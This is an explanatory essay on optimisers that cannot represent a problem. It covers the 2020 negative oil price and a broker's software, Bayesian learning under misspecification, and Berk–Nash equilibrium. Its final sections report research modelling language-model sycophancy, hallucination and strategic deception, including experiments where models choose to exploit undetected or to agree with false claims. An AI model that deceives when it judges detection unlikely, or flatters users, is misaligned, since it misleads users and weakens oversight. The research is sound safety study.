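# When problems lie outside an optimiser's representation

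## What it means for a problem to lie outside an optimiser's representation

An optimiser is a system that searches among options for the one its objective ranks highest. A route planner is an optimiser, and so is a person choosing a mortgage. An optimiser needs a representation of its situation, made up of the variables, categories, actions and hypotheses it can use to describe that situation. Optimisers mostly fail because the search stopped too early or the data ran short. They can also fail because their representation cannot express something that matters, and then searching harder or learning more within the same representation will not find it. Statisticians call one version of this failure misspecification, and decision theorists study another as unawareness. In AI research, it arises wherever an agent has to act in a world larger than itself.

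The oil market produced a clear example on 20 April 2020, when the price of a crude oil futures contract fell below zero. A futures contract commits its holder to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The main US crude oil contract, West Texas Intermediate (WTI), is physically delivered, so anyone who still holds one at expiry must collect 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma. That spring the pandemic had cut demand for oil, the tanks at Cushing were filling, and many traders who held the May contract had nowhere to store the oil. They had to sell before expiry to the few who did. *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (Zimbidis and Sircar, 2026) reports that the contract opened near $17 a barrel, dropped as low as −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63, which meant that sellers were paying buyers to take the oil. According to staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC),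 the contract had never traded below zero in the 37 years since its listing.

In its order *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the CFTC found that the online broker's price feed had classified negative prices as errors and rejected them. As a result, customers' screens did not show the real price, the order form refused limit orders below zero, and customers could not enter orders to sell what they held once the price had gone negative. The credit system, which normally liquidates an account whose collateral no longer covers its losses, also overstated the value of these accounts and did not liquidate them. A separate flaw in the software capped the deposit on a new contract at the contract's full value, which makes sense only if a buyer can lose no more than the purchase price. The deposit therefore fell with the price, and customers could open more than three times as many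 contracts as the normal rule allowed. The firm repaid customers more than $82.57 million, and the CFTC fined it a further $1.75 million.

*Oil crash busted a broker's computers and inflicted huge losses* (Bloomberg News, 2020) describes one of those customers, a day trader near Toronto. He bought 212 contracts at a displayed price of one cent a barrel, on a deposit of $30 each, when the real price was already around −$3.70. By midnight he owed $9 million. Earlier he had tried to enter an order at a negative price. The software rejected it because it could not accept negative prices, but he took the rejection as further evidence that oil could not go below zero.

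The mathematics of the trade had the same hole. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a futures contract at a fixed "strike" price, and the usual way to value one was a formula from 1976 known as Black 76. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, write the value of an option to buy, before discounting, as

C = F·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are ln(F/K) / (σ√T) ± σ√T/2.

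Here F is the current futures price, K the strike, T the time left, σ the volatility (how much the price tends to move) and N the cumulative normal distribution. If F is negative and K is positive, the formula contains the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined in the real numbers. *Practical Option Valuations of Futures Contracts with Negative Underlying Prices*, a 2020 paper, therefore lists positive prices as a requirement of Black 76.

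Black 76 assumes that prices move by percentages, dF/F = σ dW, where dW is a small random shock, so a positive price never reaches zero. The only free parameter is σ, and whatever value a trader gives it, the model assigns zero probability to a negative price. Years of extra price data would have improved the estimate of σ without changing that probability.

An older model, from Louis Bachelier's doctoral thesis of 1900, avoids this difficulty. It assumes that prices change by amounts of money, dF = σ dW, so they can fall below zero. Choi and colleagues remark that people had long regarded this as a limitation of the model. The CME, the exchange group on whose market WTI trades, already used it for products whose prices regularly go negative. On 8 April its clearing house, CME Clearing (2020), announced that it would value oil options the same way if any WTI contract settled below $8. A week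 later, in *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020), it invited firms to test negative prices on their own systems. *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), a notice of 21 April, announced the change the day after the crash.

The exchange had foreseen that prices could go negative, and Interactive Brokers had received the warnings and begun testing a fix, so Zimbidis and Sircar put it too strongly when they call the day's events "unforeseen at the time". The firm's deployed software could not represent a negative price, even though people at the firm could think about one.

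A model can represent a price and still give it almost no probability. Suppose a trader had put the daily volatility at 20%. At $17 a barrel, that corresponds to $3.40 in Bachelier's model, so the fall to −$37.63 is a move of about sixteen standard deviations. Bachelier's formula would have given that move a negligible probability, but one that could grow with new evidence or a higher σ. Black 76 gives negative prices zero probability whatever the value of σ.

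*Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) records that the exchange went back to its old formulas on 31 August. The exchange knew these models could not represent a negative price, but presumably chose them because they suited ordinary oil prices and it could switch again.

### Objective, model, options and search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it was the optimiser.

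Such a system has four parts: an objective that ranks outcomes, a model that predicts which outcome each option would lead to, a set of options the system can consider, and a search through those options. The search can only work on what the other three parts supply, and each of those can have something missing. At Interactive Brokers, the missing price was a gap in the model and the missing negative limit order was one in the options. The brokerage software was hardly an optimiser by the strict definition, since it mostly applied fixed rules. The optimiser was the trader, who was looking for a good purchase among the prices and orders that the software could show him.

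A learning system draws its model from a *hypothesis class*, the set of all models of the world it can hold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the standard example of a neural network with a fixed architecture, whose hypothesis class is the set of functions it can produce across all possible values of its weights. Black 76 has a much smaller hypothesis class, with one member for each value of σ.

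A learning problem is *realisable* when the process that generates the data is in the learner's class of hypotheses. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over hypotheses and revises it as evidence arrives. For such an agent, according to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the problem is realisable if the true environment starts with nonzero probability. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so giving it no probability has the same effect as leaving it out. A class that does not contain the true process, even approximately, is *misspecified*.

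### Three sources of error

Learning theory has a standard way of dividing up the blame when a learner does worse than it might have. Write L(f) for the average loss of a predictor f on the situations it will really meet. Let f\* be the best predictor there is, f₁ the best in the hypothesis class, f₂ the one in the class that best fits the available data, and f₃ the one that the search in fact returned. The shortfall L(f₃) − L(f\*) then splits exactly:

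L(f₃) − L(f\*) = [L(f₁) − L(f\*)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)].

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which arises when the class does not contain the best predictor. The second is the *estimation error*, which arises because the predictor that best fits a finite sample may not be the best in the class on new cases. The last is the *optimisation error*, which arises when the search does not find the best fit to the sample. Maier and colleagues treat all three as non-negative. That is true of the first two, but the optimisation error can be negative, because a search that stops early sometimes returns a predictor that fits the sample less well but does better on new cases.

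Textbooks usually describe a trade-off in which a richer class lowers the approximation error but, for a fixed amount of data, raises the estimation error, because there are more ways to fit the sample by accident. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) adds computing time to this trade-off. When time is scarcer than data, the learner may do better with a rough search, and how rough depends on the algorithm. The basic trade-off does not always hold. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that neural networks can improve on approximation and estimation together, so a richer class sometimes needs no extra data.

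More data can reduce the estimation error, and better search can reduce the optimisation error. Neither changes the approximation error, which stays the same until someone changes the class of functions being searched.

### The coin that alternates

An agent that predicts coin tosses might be able to consider only hypotheses in which the coin has the same chance p of landing heads on every toss. It can be unsure about p, and it can learn p to any precision, but the coin actually alternates between heads and tails forever.

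Half the tosses are heads, so the agent settles on p = 0.5, the hypothesis in its class that predicts least badly, as Bayesian learners in this position generally do. Its log-loss on each toss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693. The agent expects exactly this loss, since ln 2 is the average loss on a fair coin. But a forecaster that always gives 0.5 gets the same loss on any sequence of heads and tails, so the agent cannot detect a problem from its average score.

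Now an opponent who has noticed the pattern offers the agent a bet on heads at 1.1 to 1, but only when the next toss will be tails. The agent calculates that each bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05, so it accepts. It loses 1 each time. Over 100 tosses, it expects to gain 2.50 from fifty such bets but loses 50.

The agent learns nothing from fifty straight losses, even though by its own beliefs the chance of them is about one in 10¹⁵. It learns by comparing its hypotheses with one another, and after equal numbers of heads and tails, every other hypothesis in its class has predicted worse than 0.5. All the information is in the order of the tosses, which doesn't affect how well any hypothesis scores.

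More data will only bring p closer to 0.5. After 101 tosses the frequency of heads is 51/101, and the estimation error is already only about 0.00005 per toss. More search won't help, because the best fit is the frequency of heads, which the agent has already computed. A predictor that used the pattern would have zero loss, so the entire shortfall of ln 2 is approximation error.

One bit of memory fixes this problem by letting the agent's hypotheses refer to the last toss. Each hypothesis then gives one chance of heads after heads and another after tails, and the agent starts with every value of each equally likely. Once it has seen heads followed by tails k times, and never heads followed by heads, its estimate for heads after heads is 1/(k+2). At the opponent's first offer, k is 0 and the estimate is 1/2, so the agent takes the bet and loses 1. At the second offer, the estimate is 1/3 and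 the bet is worth −0.30, so the agent declines it and every later one, losing 1 in total instead of 50. Its total log-loss over the first 100 tosses is about 8.5, against 71.4 for a memoryless agent that also starts with every value equally likely.

The extra bit increases the loss slightly when there is no pattern for it to detect. On a fair coin, the larger class adds roughly one unit of log-loss over 100 tosses, because the agent has two numbers to estimate. This is a simple example of the textbook trade-off between flexibility and estimation error.

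The same example appears in forecasting, with rain in place of heads. *Calibeating* (2022) compares one forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and is always right, with another who says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days. Yet the average squared error is 0 for the first and 1/4 for the second. Looking only at every second day, as *On Individual Risk* (2014) suggests, does separate them, because on the odd days the second forecaster's forecasts still average 50% but it always rains. However, somebody has to think of sorting the days into odd and even, and the memoryless agent lacks that distinction.

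The agent lost because the bets it was offered depended on the variable it could not represent. If the opponent had offered the same bet before randomly chosen tosses, the agent would have won half of them and gained an average of 0.05 per bet, as it expected, even without knowing that variable. An opponent can create this dependence deliberately, but it can also arise by accident from how a problem is set up, as it did with the oil contract, which nobody designed to exploit a missing minus sign.

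### Five kinds of failure

The coin can stand for the other ways of failing too, which makes them easier to tell apart.

| Kind of failure | With the coin | Does more search repair it? | Does more data? | Does a richer class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | The agent's hypotheses can refer to the last toss, but it tries only a few of them and misses the alternating one | Yes | Little, if at all | Not needed, and may lengthen the search |
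| Too little data | The same agent, after a single toss | No | Yes | No, and often makes it worse at first |
| Unfamiliar but expressible input | The same agent, after long practice on the alternating coin, meets one that lands in runs | Not by itself | Yes, if it comes from the new coin | Not needed |
| Learned blind spot | The same agent practised only on fair coins and learned to ignore the last toss | Only along with new data | Yes, if the last toss matters in it | Not needed |
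| Inexpressible problem | The memoryless agent | No | No | Yes, if it adds the missing distinction |

"Out of distribution" ordinarily describes inputs that are unlike the training data, whether or not the system could express them. Conversely, a system may be unable to express a pattern that is entirely familiar. The memoryless agent can watch the alternating coin for a million tosses and still have no way to state the pattern.

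Learned blind spots are harder to distinguish from inexpressible problems because the two can look identical from outside. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them and may fail when an insect appears against a different background. Its training pictures did not require it to separate insects from foliage, but nothing suggests that it was unable to represent an insect without leaves. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example about goals, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which goal the agent had learned.

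The natural test is to train the same system on data in which the neglected feature matters. If the failure goes away, it was a blind spot. If it persists, the cause is less clear, because the class may lack the feature or the search may have failed to find it. The strong Go programs that misjudge circular groups of stones raise this difficulty.

More data could not have helped at Interactive Brokers, because the feed discarded the data that would have provided the correction. Those data arrived between 2:08 and 2:30 that afternoon, while the price was below zero.

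### How much time and memory?

Whether a problem is inexpressible depends on the agent's resources as well as on the problem. Most of the hard cases come from this dependence on resources.

Memory limits are the simpler case. An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2^b internal states. To predict a repeating sequence without error, it must be in a different state at each point of the cycle, so the cycle can be no longer than 2^b tosses. One bit is enough for the alternating coin. Ten bits are enough for any cycle of up to 1,024 tosses, but not for any cycle of 1,025, even one that might look simple to an agent with more memory.

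Limits on computing time are harder to classify. Suppose the tosses come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a secret starting number into a stream of bits with no visible pattern. If an agent's hypothesis class contains every short program, it contains the truth, so the problem is formally realisable. But finding the starting number may take longer than the agent will exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and it counts the output of such generators as random content for that observer. Encryption raises the same difficulty. In Shannon's information theory, an intercepted message can carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans even if nobody can decode it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative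 to what the receiver can compute.

With unlimited computing, the generator is a case of poor search. On any realistic computing budget, no search the agent can run will help, and the pattern might as well not be in the class. A solution that the agent could write down in principle but never find or evaluate does not help it choose, so it seems best to count the problem as inexpressible for that agent on that budget, and to state the budget.

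A related difficulty arises when the agent has the right model but cannot work out what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true physics of its world and the exact starting conditions, but can infer the consequences only very roughly. They call its uncertainty *logical* because it doesn't come from a missing observation. They add that someone who has worked out more of the consequences can sell the agent a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. This opponent needs only more computation, whereas the coin agent's opponent had an extra variable.

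Taken strictly, realisability almost never holds for an agent that is part of the world it models, because, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, the agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact copy of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as one large computation that runs the agent as a part of itself. If every omission made a problem inexpressible, every problem would be inexpressible and the term would be useless. Inexpressibility is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on whether the best available approximation is good enough for the decision at hand. Had WTI settled at minus five cents, a model with a floor at zero would still have been wrong, but the trader with 212 contracts bought at a cent would have lost only about $12,700. WTI actually settled at −$37.63, and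 the same error cost him millions.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. The trading platform had a setting for products with negative prices, but the firm had not yet applied it to oil futures. The system could not express a negative oil price on 20 April if the setting is treated as fixed, but it could if the system includes the programmers, who could test and change the configuration. The firm told the CFTC that by 22 April it had changed enough that customers would have been able to see a negative price and trade at it.

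## Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner whose hypothesis class excludes the truth still compares the hypotheses it has, and it usually becomes nearly certain of one of them. Any agent smaller than its world is in this position to some degree, so it matters how wrong that hypothesis can be and what happens when the agent acts on it.

Statisticians usually measure the error of a hypothesis by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the truth. If P is the true distribution of an observation x, and Q is the distribution that the hypothesis gives, then

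D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. This is the extra log-loss per observation, on average, that a forecaster suffers by using Q instead of P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen, as Black 76 did with negative oil prices. In these terms, a hypothesis class is misspecified if the divergence from the truth to its members stays above some positive number.

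### Certainty about a falsehood

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent has only two hypotheses about it: that it lands heads 30% of the time, or that it does so 80% of the time. Their divergences from the truth are

D(0.5‖0.3) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087 nats,

D(0.5‖0.8) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats.

After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the result. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and a tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125. After 100 tosses with fifty heads, an agent that started at even odds favours 0.3 by 1.3125⁵⁰, or roughly 800,000 to 1. The divergences give the same figure, because the odds equal e to the power of 100 × (0.223 − 0.087).

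The agent's forecasts get worse as it learns. When it believed equally in the two hypotheses, it gave heads a probability of 0.55, the average of 0.3 and 0.8, which was close to the true value of 0.5. After 100 tosses it gives heads 0.30, and would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails and is worth only 50 cents. Putting 60% of its belief on 0.3 and 40% on 0.8 would have made its forecast exactly 0.5. But Bayes' rule does not stop at that mixture, because updating with it presupposes that one of the hypotheses is true and keeps moving belief towards whichever predicts better.

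Luck can delay this result. If 57 or more of the first 100 tosses are heads, which happens about one time in ten, the agent favours 0.8 instead. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it still favours 0.8 is about 1 in 15,000.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under regularity conditions, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. Berk also showed that the beliefs need not settle down within that set. Suppose the learner's only two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and the coin is actually fair. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the odds between them depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. A quite ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails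 favours 0.7 by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner will swing forever between near-certainty of one falsehood and near-certainty of the other. If the truth is among the hypotheses, the beliefs converge on it instead.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to classes with infinitely many parameters. The extended result holds if the class is not too large and the prior puts enough probability near the best hypothesis.

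### When the learner misses its best hypothesis

A Bayesian learner can fail to find even the best of its hypotheses, although these theorems might suggest otherwise. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) constructed a simple problem where this happens.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus Gaussian noise. On tails, x and y are both zero. The learner has to predict y from x. Its hypotheses are polynomials, from a flat line up to degree 50, all of which assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The right prediction is a flat line at zero, which is in the simplest part of the class, and the learner gives that part substantial prior probability. The hypotheses are wrong only about the noise, which is absent from about half of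 the points.

In the simulations, those noiseless points make the learner predict y poorly, even though they lie exactly on the line it should find. As data accumulate, the learner puts most of its belief on ever more complex models. Without the noiseless points, the same learner does very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the way a Bayesian forecast averages over hypotheses. The average can behave quite differently from any of them, just as a 60/40 mixture of the 0.3 and 0.8 coins forecasts like a fair coin. Many wiggly curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere together give a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis can express. The mixture therefore achieves a lower log-loss than the best single hypothesis, and the learner keeps its belief on the wiggly curves, even though they are a bad guide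 to the average value of y. So a gap in one part of the representation (the noise) can make the learner get another part (the line) wrong, even though it could express that part correctly.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability it gave to the data. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

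posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the learner learns nothing. In between, each observation counts as a fraction of one.

Choosing η is difficult. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries several values. For each one, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log-loss of predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total. This total doesn't reward a mixture for predicting well only when its hypotheses are averaged. Scoring the averaged forecast would be more orthodox for a Bayesian, but it tends to select an η close to 1 and doesn't improve the predictions.

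With 100 data points in the polynomial problem, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. In Grünwald and van Ommen's other experiments, it did hardly any worse than ordinary updating when the model was correct. The evidence that ordinary updating fails here comes from simulations, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to show whether real data cause the same trouble.

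Learning more slowly does not add a missing hypothesis. At η = 0.4, the agent whose only hypotheses are the 0.3 and 0.8 coins would still favour 0.3 by about 230 to 1 after 100 typical tosses. Slower learning helps when the class contains a good hypothesis that the learner would otherwise miss.

### Competing with the best available hypothesis

A learner in this position can still have a guarantee, provided that it compares itself with its own best hypothesis and not with the truth. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, work out how good that guarantee can be. They take a hypothesis class Θ and a larger class Φ of processes that might really generate the data. The learner's *regret* is its expected log-loss minus that of the hypothesis in Θ closest to the truth. They look for the forecaster Q whose regret is smallest in the worst case:

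min over Q, max over P in Φ, of [D(P‖Q) − D(P‖P\*)],

where P\* is the member of Θ closest to P.

Under fairly mild conditions, this minimum depends almost entirely on the hypothesis class rather than on how many other processes might be generating the data. For example, a learner might predict 1,000 tosses of a coin and compete with every hypothesis that puts the coin's bias between 0.25 and 0.75. If the true bias lies in that range, the learner's worst-case regret on the last toss is 0.9798/2,000 nats. If the true bias can be anything from 0 to 1, the regret is 0.9816/2,000 nats, which is also about 0.0005.

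So the learner loses very little more than the best available hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be bad. If the coin always lands heads, the best hypothesis in the class is 0.75, which has a log-loss of 0.288 nats on every toss, and the guarantee does not limit this loss. Compared with its best hypothesis, the memoryless agent facing the alternating coin also learned very well, since it did only about 2.1 nats worse over 100 tosses.

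Comparing a learner with the closest hypothesis is meaningless when the truth can produce an outcome that every hypothesis rules out. Vituri and Feder discuss such a case, in which the hypotheses leave out some of the symbols that can appear in the data. Even the closest hypothesis then has an infinite expected loss, so matching it puts no limit on the learner's loss.

The forecaster with the smallest regret averages over processes in Φ, including some outside the hypothesis class, which a learner confined to its class cannot do. Vituri and Feder therefore also analyse learners that may average only over their own hypotheses. In the coin example, such a learner's total regret over a series of tosses is about 0.3 bits higher than if the truth had been in the class, however long the series. They also cite an exception with infinitely many parameters, where the truth can have endless small components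 but the hypotheses allow only one. Because of what the class leaves out, the best achievable total regret then grows roughly with the square of log n instead of with log n, although the regret per observation still falls towards zero.

This is consistent with the polynomial problem. The guarantee concerns log-loss, and by that measure the polynomial learner did better than its best hypothesis. It failed on squared error, which was what its user cared about. An agent that needs assurance about its decisions has to get it from other methods, such as those that replace complete hypotheses with sets of partial ones.

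### When actions choose the data

So far, the learner's beliefs have not affected the data it receives. But when an agent acts on its beliefs, its actions affect what it observes next, so a false belief can produce evidence that supports it. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced an equilibrium concept for this situation called *Berk–Nash equilibrium*.

Suppose a fisherman can fish in a west pond or an east pond, and has always fished in the west. He believes a single shoal moves between them, so that if the chance of a catch in the west is θ, the chance in the east must be 1 − θ. In fact the ponds have separate stocks, and the chance of a catch is 60% in the west and 90% in the east.

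1. His habit determines his data. He catches something on 60% of days and learns nothing directly about the east pond.
2. He comes to believe the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often he takes it. This is θ = 0.6, which fits his data perfectly.
3. He chooses the best action according to that belief. It gives the west 60% and the east 40%, so he fishes in the west.
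4. This is the habit he started with, so nothing changes.

An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best response to a belief that the action itself generates. The name combines Berk's result about beliefs with the game theorist John Nash's idea of an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by acting differently. The east pond is also an equilibrium, so how often the fisherman catches fish depends on where he starts. If he had started at the east pond, he would have caught fish on 90% of days, concluded that θ = 0.1, and stayed.

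It would be natural to reply that he should just try the other pond. This helps less than one might expect. Say he spends 90 days in the west, with 54 catches, and 10 days in the east, with 9. Anybody who kept separate tallies would see 60% against 90% and move. The fisherman pools them, because to him a catch in the east and an empty day in the west both mean that the shoal was in the east. That gives 55 days in favour of the west and 45 in favour of the east, so his best fit is θ = 0.55 and he goes back to the west. In general he settles on

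θ = w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.1,

where w is the share of days he spends in the west, and he prefers the west whenever w is above 80%. His notebook contains the evidence he needs. He lacks the hypothesis that both ponds are good.

If both ponds are poor, he may never settle on one. Suppose the chance of a catch is 20% in the west and 30% in the east. After fishing in the west for a while, he becomes convinced that the fish are in the east, and after a while in the east he becomes convinced that they are in the west. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that much earlier work assumed that the agent's action converges, and sometimes it does not.

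Esponda and Pouzo later proposed a broader concept, *Berk–Nash rationalisability*, to cover these cases. The procedure starts with all of the agent's actions and removes each one that is not a best response to any belief that some mixture of the remaining actions could generate, repeating until no more can be removed. Under suitable conditions, the surviving set contains, with probability one, every action that a Bayesian learner keeps returning to. With two poor ponds, neither action is an equilibrium but both are rationalisable.

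### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to three common faults of language models: *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong), *hallucination* (stating falsehoods confidently) and *strategic deception* (deceiving somebody for gain at the risk of being caught). They argue that these faults can be rational responses to a misspecified model of the world, which would explain why better rewards do not always remove them.

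Their model of sycophancy has the same structure as the two ponds. The user holds a false belief, and the agent can agree with it or correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 with probability pₛ, and correction with probability pₕ. The agent assumes these probabilities are θ and 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which people usually reward both. This gives four main cases.

| True rewards | What the misspecified agent does in the long run | What an agent that knows the true rewards does |
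|---|---|---|
| pₕ above 0.5, pₛ below 0.5 | Corrects the user | Corrects the user |
| pₛ above 0.5, pₕ below 0.5 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 0.5 | May settle on either | Whichever pays more |
| Both below 0.5 | Need not settle, and can alternate | Whichever pays more |

To rule out sycophancy in this model, a trainer must therefore keep the reward for agreement below 0.5 and the reward for honesty above 0.5. Rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. If correction succeeds 90% of the time and agreement 60%, the agent can still get stuck on agreement, as the fisherman did in the west.

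Xu and colleagues apply the same theorem to hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a truthful but less polished answer.

Comparing the agent with one that knows the true rewards overstates the harm of misspecification, because an agent that knows the rewards has nothing to learn. An agent whose hypothesis class includes every pair of reward probabilities could also get stuck on agreement if it initially expected little reward from honesty and never tried it. A misspecified agent can stay stuck even after trying honesty repeatedly and doing well.

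For strategic deception they use a different model. Honesty pays a fixed amount H. Deception pays S if it succeeds and F if somebody catches it, with S > H > F. A rational agent deceives when it thinks that the chance of detection is below

c = (S − H)/(S − F).

The true chance is above c, so honesty is the better choice. But the agent can only believe values within a fixed interval. If it deceives and observes what happens, its belief moves to the point in the interval nearest the true chance and stops there.

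If the whole interval lies below c, the agent deceives forever, whatever happens to it, and if the whole interval lies above c, it is always honest. If the interval extends to both sides of c, honesty is an equilibrium, but a precarious one. An honest agent never tests its belief about detection, so it could just as well hold an optimistic belief that tempts it to deceive. Deception is rationalisable in this case but not an equilibrium, because an agent that kept deceiving would discover the risk.

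### Two experiments on six models

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, without retraining any of them. Each model's prompt contained a record of its latest ten choices and their results, which stood in for the agent's beliefs.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose between AGREE and CORRECT. The prompt told it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to use the record to find out what earned rewards. The experimenters tried a ten-by-ten grid of values for the two reward probabilities, with ten runs of 50 choices at each point.

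The results broadly followed the theory. When correction was usually rewarded and agreement usually wasn't, the models rarely agreed with the user by the end of a run. When the rewards were reversed, they nearly always agreed. When both were usually rewarded, the rate of agreement varied widely, and some runs got stuck on agreeing. When neither was usually rewarded, the models switched between the two answers most often.

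In the deception experiment, the model could choose EXPLOIT, which earned 100 points, or lost 100 if the security system detected it, or REPORT, which always earned 10. These payoffs put the threshold c at 90/200 = 0.45. The experimenters varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 1 and gave the models one of three prompts. The "overconfident" prompt set the believed risk below 10%, and the "pessimistic" prompt set it above 90%. The "conflicted" prompt told the model to use the observed frequency of detection but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

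Overconfident models chose EXPLOIT almost every time, even when detection was certain and each attempt lost them 100 points. Pessimistic models almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. Conflicted models exploited less as the risk rose, but often kept exploiting to some extent at risks above 0.45, where honesty is the only equilibrium in theory.

### Do the models have such a hypothesis class?

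We learn little about this from the deception experiment, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The overconfident prompt even included the statement that the model would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows instructions will behave as the theorem predicts, regardless of which hypotheses it can hold. The experiment does show that a prompt can make a model disregard overwhelming evidence.

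The sycophancy experiment is more informative, because the prompt did not specify how agreement relates to reward. Xu and colleagues assume that training on human preferences has already taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. But agents without that confusion could produce the same pattern. Consider an agent that keeps separate tallies for agreement and correction, expects an answer with no recent record to succeed half the time, and always picks the answer with the higher estimate. If agreement succeeds 80% of the time, the agent has no reason to try correction. If both answers usually fail, its estimate for the one it is using soon falls below the 50% it expects from the other, so it keeps switching. Its behaviour falls into the same four regions, with the same boundaries at 0.5. Yet its hypothesis class contains the truth, and the failures come from a short memory and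 too little exploration.

An even cruder rule, which repeats an answer after a reward and switches after a failure, would behave in much the same way without any hypotheses. It switches on 80% of turns when both answers succeed 20% of the time, but on only 20% of turns when both succeed 80% of the time. In the second case, a short stretch of choices will often consist mostly of one answer.

A record like the fisherman's notebook would distinguish these explanations. It would show a model 90 cases of agreement, 54 of them rewarded, and 10 cases of correction, 9 of them rewarded. A model that treated the two probabilities as θ and 1 − θ would keep agreeing, whereas one that kept separate tallies would switch to correction. The published experiments do not include this test.

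A large language model can probably represent the missing possibility, since any of the six can write that users often reward both agreement and honesty. A model may still not use this idea when it chooses an answer, but that would be a learned blind spot, which suitable training might remove. The theorem describes an agent that no evidence could correct. The experiments also leave open whether the same dynamics occur during training, when rewards change a model's weights and not just the text it is given.

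The theory may still be right about some systems. The experiments show only that six models, given short records of rewards, behaved roughly as a misspecified agent would. This is weaker than the claim by Xu and colleagues that the results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models.

### Shaping beliefs instead of rewards

Xu and colleagues use their theory to propose *subjective model engineering*, which restricts what an agent can believe so that bad behaviour never looks worthwhile to it. Designers usually try to encourage good behaviour by adjusting the rewards instead. Xu and colleagues define a system as safe if none of its rationalisable actions is unsafe. In the deception model, this means keeping every belief the agent can hold about detection above the threshold c.

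They suggest several ways to do this. Designers could give a system a separate risk-assessing module that cannot output a probability below some minimum. Designers could also add more examples of failure and caution to the training data, or find the circuits in a network that represent the chance of detection and disable its capacity for optimistic estimates. The experiments tested only prompts, not these methods.

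The proposal deliberately uses the failure this section describes. An optimistic belief that no evidence can change is dangerous, but a pessimistic one is meant to act as a safeguard. This works in the deception game because an agent that is certain it will be caught has no reason to cheat.

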